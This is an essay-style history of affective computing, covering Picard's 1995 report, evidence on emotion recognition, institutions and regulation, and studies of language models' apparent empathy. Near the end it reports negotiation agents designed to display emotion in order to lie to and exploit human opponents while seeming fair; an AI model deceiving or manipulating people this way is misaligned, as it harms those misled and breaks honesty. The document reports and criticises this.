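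In the 2001 experiment, the program also separated emotions that were similar in arousal but different in valence, which is evidence against the view many psychologists had held that bodily signals reveal only arousal. The experiment does not show that the program could recognize what the person felt, because its answers were scored against the emotion the person was trying to produce. The person was also sitting fairly still while trying to produce each emotion.

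Picard warned in 2003 that it "would be wrong to conclude" that computers could recognize people's emotions with 80% accuracy. She compared the experiment to early speech recognizers that could tell which of eight digits a person had spoken. The program had to choose one of eight emotions, but most emotional states in daily life are less distinct. Kagan had compared emotions to weather, in which only extremes such as blizzards have names, and Picard did not expect computers to match human labels for the states in between. Her group had by then turned to the narrower problem of distinguishing people's state when all is going well with a computer from their state when it annoys them.

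### Wearable sensors and daily life

In 1995 Picard thought emotion research was stuck partly because it took place in laboratories, where people may feel it is inappropriate to show emotions such as disgust. She proposed putting sensors into clothes and jewellery. A computer worn all day could record pulse, breathing and skin conductance along with what the wearer was doing, and the wearer would decide who saw the results. She hoped this would help people find the causes of their stress and give psychologists data they could not otherwise get.

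For *Wearable and Automotive Systems for Affect Recognition from Physiology*, Healey (2000) built several wearable devices, including silver rings and a shoe insole that measured skin conductance, and a satchel with a camera on its strap that took a picture every two minutes to record the context. When people wore the sensors while walking, jogging and talking, movement often masked any sign of emotion. In one day's record, muscle activity rose in the morning because the wearer carried the equipment on the shoulder where the sensor was. Emotional episodes were rare, and the wearer did not recognize them.

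Healey had more success in cars, where people move less. Using data from over 36 hours of driving, her algorithms recognized levels of stress with 96% accuracy when she defined stress by the driving conditions, and 89% when she used drivers' questionnaires. The 96% figure is harder to interpret as a measure of emotion, because drivers in a city also steer and brake more than drivers at rest. Healey listed motion among the confounding variables.

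### The dispute over expressions

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published the best-known objection to emotion recognition in 2019, in a review called *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They examined how often people in a given emotional state make the expected facial expression, and how often that expression means something else. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But Barrett put the share of angry people who scowl at under 30%, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad joke.

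Both problems affect a computer, which has to infer the emotion from the scowl. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone is angry 5% of the time, and scowls in 30% of angry moments and 5% of all others. Only about a quarter of their scowls would come from anger. A system that reported anger at every scowl would usually be wrong, however accurately it detected scowls.

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same journal. They agreed that six faces for six emotions was a poor model, but thought its failure revealed little about expression in general. They argued that people express many more than six states, and use the voice, posture and gaze as well as the face. In 2021 Cowen and other colleagues used a neural network to examine six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts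 around the world. Barrett pointed out that the network had learned its categories from English speakers in India, so it reproduced their judgements of faces. The videos also had no record of what the people in them felt.

The reply is persuasive as a criticism of the six-emotion model, but it does not give engineers what they need, because an expression can be common at weddings everywhere and still be a poor guide to one guest's feelings. Barrett's objection applies less to Picard's 1995 proposal than to a camera meant to read any passing face, since Picard wanted a computer to learn one person's habits and take the context into account. Her proposal still depends on that person being reasonably consistent. The evidence from bodily signals is no more reassuring than the evidence from faces. In 2018 Erika Siegel, Barrett and colleagues combined 202 studies of bodily responses and found no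 distinctive pattern for each emotion. Even Heraz and Clynes accepted that nobody had found consistent, universal patterns of this kind.

### Recognition outside the laboratory

Consumer watches now carry several of the sensors that Healey had to build, but differences between people remain a major problem. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025) compares personal and general models using only the heart's electrical signal, and attributes the general models' poor performance mainly to these differences. *Take it Personally* (2026) adds that models trained in laboratories rarely work in real life, where movement disturbs the sensors and emotions differ in clarity and intensity from those that experimenters induce.

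A system can score well on a standard dataset without recognizing emotion. Many researchers test their systems on WESAD, a set of recordings of volunteers who gave a speech and did mental arithmetic, which were meant to cause stress, and watched funny clips, which were meant to amuse them. Speaking changes a person's breathing whether or not they are nervous, so a program could score well by detecting speech rather than stress. *From Stress to Affect* (2026) acknowledges that its own results on WESAD may partly reflect such patterns, even though it tested the model on people whose recordings were not used in training.

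The most favourable recent evidence comes from *FEEL* (Singh and Gupta, 2026), which compared 19 public datasets of skin conductance and optical pulse readings. Models trained on real-life recordings transferred well to laboratory recordings, with an F1 score of 0.79. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and 1 is perfect. The result supports Picard's view that researchers should collect their data in everyday life. It is also consistent with the finding that laboratory models fail in real life, since that finding concerns transfer in the opposite direction.

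Researchers who work with such data have also set less ambitious goals. The task in *Take it Personally* was to detect whether a person was having an intense emotional episode, without identifying the emotion.

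## How a research field grew from the report, 1996 to 2026

### The column, the chapter and the book

After the journal's rejection, Picard had about a year left before her tenure review, and her computer vision papers usually took longer than that to appear. She turned to outlets without peer review. The *Wired* column she wrote with Negroponte came out in April 1996. David Stork then asked her for a chapter on HAL's emotions for *HAL's Legacy*, a 1997 book comparing the computer in *2001* with real ones. Stork had approached the most famous person in each field for the other chapters, and he and Picard joked that she was the only person in hers. A Metroactive reviewer called her chapter, "Does HAL Cry Digital Tears?", well written and entertaining.

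Picard signed the contract for her book *Affective Computing* in 1996, had her first son, and finished the manuscript nine months later. She included a new copy in her tenure case, but her peer-reviewed journal papers were all about image retrieval, and some reviewers wondered whether a different Rosalind Picard had written the book. MIT gave her tenure anyway. The Media Lab's director told her the case had gone through "like a hot knife through butter", though she suspected that no other institution would have welcomed it so warmly.

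### What changed between the report and the book

Picard reused much of the 1995 report in her 1997 book, sometimes word for word. Near the start of both, she lists things she does not intend to do, beginning with using computers to perform cingulotomies, a brain operation for severe depression. The second item in the report is building "emotional computers", which the book replaces with studying how people feel about their computers. In the book's opening sentence, she proposes machines that recognize, express "and in some cases, 'have'" emotions. She now also wanted computers to regulate and use their own emotions, which she had left out of her table of cases in 1995.

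Picard had already written in the summary of the 1995 report that computers that make intelligent decisions "may require" emotions, so this was less of a reversal than it looks. Two years later she had made that possibility part of the programme. Then she grew more cautious again. In *Affective Computing for HCI* (Picard, 1999), she wrote that some machines are useful as rigid tools and should stay that way. In 2003 she accepted that intelligence might not require emotion, even though every intelligent creature we know of has it. Engineers might find a substitute for emotion, just as the wheel does some of the work of legs though no animal has wheels. In accepting this, she conceded the main point of Sloman's review of the book.

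The book's definition adds one word to the 1995 report's, changing "influences emotions" to "deliberately influences". The original wording includes any program that angers its user by crashing. The new wording excludes such accidents, although "relates to" is still vague enough to include most of them. When Picard misquotes the 1995 definition in her memoir, she also replaces "or" with "and", which read literally limits it to computing that does all three things. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Affective Video Content Analysis*, quote a 1997 definition that ends with "or other affective phenomena", a phrase missing from the definition in the book's introduction. Picard has continued to use "deliberately", including in a podcast for Singularity University.

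### The people who built the institutions

By her own account, Picard did little to organize the early meetings. She names twelve people who did, among them Lola Cañamero, Robert Trappl, Paolo Petta, Ana Paiva and Jianhua Tao. Cañamero ran a symposium on emotion and intelligence for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1998, and Trappl and Petta held a workshop in Vienna in 1999. Picard often spoke at such meetings, as did Sloman, one of her sharpest critics.

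Much of the early money came from Europe. From 2004 to 2007 the European Union funded HUMAINE, a network of research groups working on emotion and computing, which the psychologist Roddy Cowie led from Belfast. Picard thought it put Europe well ahead of the United States, where she remembered funding agencies as less willing to take risks. American grants did fund some individual projects. The National Cancer Institute, for example, supported a system by Stacy Marsella that taught mothers of children with cancer to cope with their emotions.

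The first International Conference on Affective Computing and Intelligent Interaction (ACII) took place in Beijing in 2005, and Tao, Tieniu Tan and Picard edited its proceedings. In 2007 researchers founded a professional society, the HUMAINE Association, which later became the Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing. The *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* followed in 2010, with Jonathan Gratch as founding editor. Gratch had come to the subject through a US Army-funded project to add emotions to a computer model of human thinking. In *The field of Affective Computing*, Gratch (2021) gave the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles, as 7.17, one of the highest in computer science.

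### Who founded the field?

Later writers disagree about the year Picard introduced affective computing. Hegde and Jayalath (2025), in *Emotions in the Loop*, note that people credit her with introducing it in 1995. Gratch writes that she coined the term in 1997, and Xue and colleagues also date the concept to that year. But 1997 is too late for the term, since it is the title of the 1995 report. The mistake is easy to make because her 1997 book was the version people could buy and cite. Even Hegde and Jayalath take the piano tutor example from the book, though Picard had already described it in the report.

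It is harder to say whether she founded the field, because people had been synthesizing emotional speech and recognizing facial expressions before 1995. Some later work also owes little to her. Most of the models Gratch describes for predicting how people will feel build on appraisal theory, in which emotions arise when a person compares events with their own goals. Andrew Ortony and two colleagues had published an influential version of this theory in 1988. HUMAINE drew heavily on psychologists and speech researchers with their own research programmes. Much of this research would probably have gone ahead without Picard, but under several different names.

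Picard argued that all of this work was one subject, and she gave it the name that the conference, the journal and eventually the society adopted. To that extent the 1995 report founded the field, although its influence came largely through a book that far more people read. Other people did most of the work of developing the field.

### What researchers chose to study

*Expanding the Role of Affective Phenomena in Multimodal Interaction Research* (Mathur, Matarić and Morency, 2023) offers a way to compare Picard's agenda with the field's later work. The researchers searched 16,966 conference papers for words such as "emotion" and "valence" in the title or abstract. That left 910 papers published between 1994 and 2022, of which 547 came from ACII and the rest from conferences on language processing and on interaction through several channels, such as speech and gesture. The number of papers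 rose substantially in the last decade of that period. The researchers then sorted the papers by main focus.

| Main focus | Share of the 910 papers |
|---|---:|
| Recognizing affect | 41% |
| Expressing affect | 9% |
| Both recognizing and expressing it | 1% |
| Using affect to understand people's social behaviour and thinking | 6% |
| Frameworks and psychological studies | 17% |
| Tools, interfaces and datasets | 9% |
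| Other | 17% |

So about half the papers are about the two abilities Picard asked for in 1995. This doesn't show that researchers were following her, because Mathur and colleagues did not trace citations. The ACII proceedings they used also begin in 2009, so the first two conferences are missing.

Convenience explains the pattern at least as well. As Picard pointed out in 1995, recognizing emotions is an ordinary classification problem once the list of emotions is fixed, and engineers already had tools for such problems. Public competitions, starting with one at the Interspeech conference in 2009, gave them shared data and a score to beat. Nobody has an equally simple score for whether a tutor encouraged a pupil at the right moment. In 1995 Picard also thought that expression was further along than recognition, and she expected the most from machines that could do both. Researchers have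 since written more than four papers on recognition for every one on expression, and hardly any on combining the two.

The 6% amounts to 52 papers, in which researchers used emotion to help detect depression, deception, sarcasm and the like. Adapting to a frustrated user is a different task, and papers about it may be listed under other headings, so the table doesn't show how many researchers were building anything like the piano teacher. It does suggest that many stopped at recognizing emotion, which for Picard was only a means of helping the pupil.

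### The piano teacher in the classroom

Picard's group kept working on teaching. At a lecture in December 1997, MIT News reported, she showed a video of glasses that detected a furrowed brow, so that a remote teacher would know when a student was confused. Later her lab helped Art Graesser's group at the University of Memphis develop emotion recognition for a computer tutor, AutoTutor. In 2010 Sidney D'Mello, Graesser and colleagues tested a version that responded to boredom, confusion and frustration with supportive remarks. Among 84 students, those who knew little about the subject learned more from it than from the ordinary version, but only in the second session. It did not help students who already knew more. These results give the 1995 scenario some support, though a pupil who is doing well may prefer a tutor that teaches without such remarks.

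Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as the face, voice or pulse, in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A school in the EU could not now use the computer piano teacher as Picard described it, because it watches the pupil's face and perhaps "other physical changes".

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines give the example of a language-learning app that reads emotions. People may use it on their own, but a school may not require its students to use it. A pupil practising at home could presumably use Picard's piano teacher on the same terms, although the Act treats permitted emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever deploys it to inform the people it is used on. Under the guidelines, the medical exception is narrow. It can cover a tool that assists an autistic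 student, but not general monitoring of stress at work. The ban does not cover a tutor that judges frustration only from what a pupil types, rather than from the pupil's face, because the content of a text is not biometric data.

One reason the legislators gave was that emotion recognition is unreliable and that expressions vary between cultures and individuals. Like Barrett's similar objection, this applies less to a computer teacher that learns one pupil's habits. In 2019 the AI Now Institute called for a ban on affect recognition in important decisions. Gratch complains that the institute condemned a whole technology on evidence about one narrow use, reading basic emotions from pictures of faces without context.

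The other reason was the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils. This concern applies fully to Picard's teacher, and greater accuracy would make it more pressing. In 1995 Picard assumed that people would take part willingly and choose what to reveal. She imagined office workers setting their wearable computers to show colleagues only a few states, such as pleasure and interest. Someone whose employer or school requires the system has much less choice.

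### The other applications

Some of the things Picard wanted now exist without the emotion sensing she thought they would need. She imagined a program that would search catalogues overnight for clothes, furniture and music its owner would like, having learned their taste partly from their emotional reactions. Shops and streaming services now make such recommendations, mostly based on what people click, buy and watch to the end. She also wanted e-mail programs to detect the sender's emotion and send it with the message, because smileys were so limited. People now have many more smileys to choose from, and they still pick them by hand, which lets them decide what to convey.

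Researchers more directly took up Picard's idea of labelling pictures by the feelings they evoke. In 1995 she suggested that a few emotion labels might index film compactly, so that someone could ask for the thrilling shots. *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2017 collection of nearly 44,000 photographs labelled with the emotions they evoked. Volunteers recruited online saw each picture for exactly six seconds, because the researchers wanted their immediate reaction. Wang and colleagues still consider automated understanding of emotion in images and video to be at an early stage.

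Wearable sensors have been most successful in health. Picard's memoir describes Jodie, an autistic woman who was upset that her talk had been delayed and began to pace. A friend told her to stop. Data from her wristband later showed that her skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had fallen while she paced and risen when she switched to repetitive movements. After seeing the data, the friend said he would not tell her to stop again. The anecdote covers one person on one evening, and Picard had a financial interest in the company that made the wristband, but it illustrates a use she had foreseen in 1995, in which a computer helps one person understand another.

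Picard later co-founded another company, Empatica, to develop wearable sensors. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared its Embrace wristband for detecting certain epileptic seizures from movement and skin conductance. Seizure detection, whose purpose is not to measure emotion, is one of the best-established medical uses of her sensors.

### The wager on feigned emotion

Picard predicted that computers would one day be better than people at feigning emotion, which seemed a remote prospect in the 1990s. Early evidence that she might be right came from a conversational character that her student Timothy Bickmore built for a month-long exercise programme. It asked users how they felt, showed concern and was open about its limited abilities. Users doubted that it really cared, but on both day 7 and day 27 they liked and trusted it more than a second group liked and trusted a version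 without these social skills.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which judges held five-minute written conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a human persona, for the human 73% of the time. Picard had argued that no machine would pass such a test without perceiving and expressing emotion.

Also in 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence that psychologists use on people. In a typical question, the test-taker reads about a situation and chooses what the person in it feels, or how best to handle it. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people in the original validation studies. This shows that the models know a good deal about emotion, but the tests didn't measure how sympathetic they sound.

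Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues came closer to testing the wager. In four experiments with 556 participants, they compared a language model's written replies to people's personal experiences with replies by humans, including trained crisis-line responders. Participants rated the model's replies as more compassionate, and still preferred them when they knew which replies were the model's. Matan Rubin and colleagues then ran nine studies with 6,282 participants in which a model wrote all the replies. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The two results are compatible, since labeling a reply as a model's can lower its rating and still leave it rated above a human's reply.

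Picard's prediction has held for short written exchanges, even in experiments with models that are now out of date. These experiments did not test the harder tasks of speaking with a worried voice or keeping a convincing facial expression through a long conversation.

### Manipulation and privacy

An old objection to computers that feign emotion becomes more serious as they get better at it. MIT News reported that one worry raised in the 1997 lecture was that computers might invade people's privacy and feign affect to "manipulate or deceive us". In 2003 Eva Hudlicka, who worked on computer models of emotion herself, stated the case against affective computing in its harshest form so that Picard could answer it. She wrote that emotions are private, so any attempt to detect or manipulate a user's emotions is "the ultimate breach of ethics", and that people will come to distrust computers that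 try.

Picard replied with the example of a boss who yells at an employee. The employee does nothing wrong by noticing the anger or by offering information that might calm the boss. People also play music to cheer up a friend and eat chocolate to cheer themselves up. She agreed that there could be unscrupulous uses, such as misleading customers or soothing an emotion that was doing someone good.

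Her examples refute the claim that detecting emotion is always wrong. But the boss is showing his anger openly, whereas a skin sensor may detect feelings its wearer is trying to hide. The boss also has the power in that office, and the EU's ban mainly addresses the reverse case, in which the boss reads the employee's emotions.

Gratch reports that he and two colleagues designed software agents that displayed emotion to help them lie in negotiations. The agents exploited their human opponents while convincing them they had been treated fairly. Picard had told her student that advertisers and politicians manipulate emotions too, but a program can hold millions of conversations at once and adjust its manner to each person. The AI Act also prohibits deliberately manipulative systems that cause significant harm, though harm is hard to prove when the victim feels well treated.

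In 2009 Picard co-founded Affectiva, which made the wristband that Jodie wore. She left after the company began to focus on reading faces for advertisers. In 2015 she told Raffi Khatchadourian of *The New Yorker* that Affectiva had strayed from its original mission of helping people who have great difficulty perceiving emotion.
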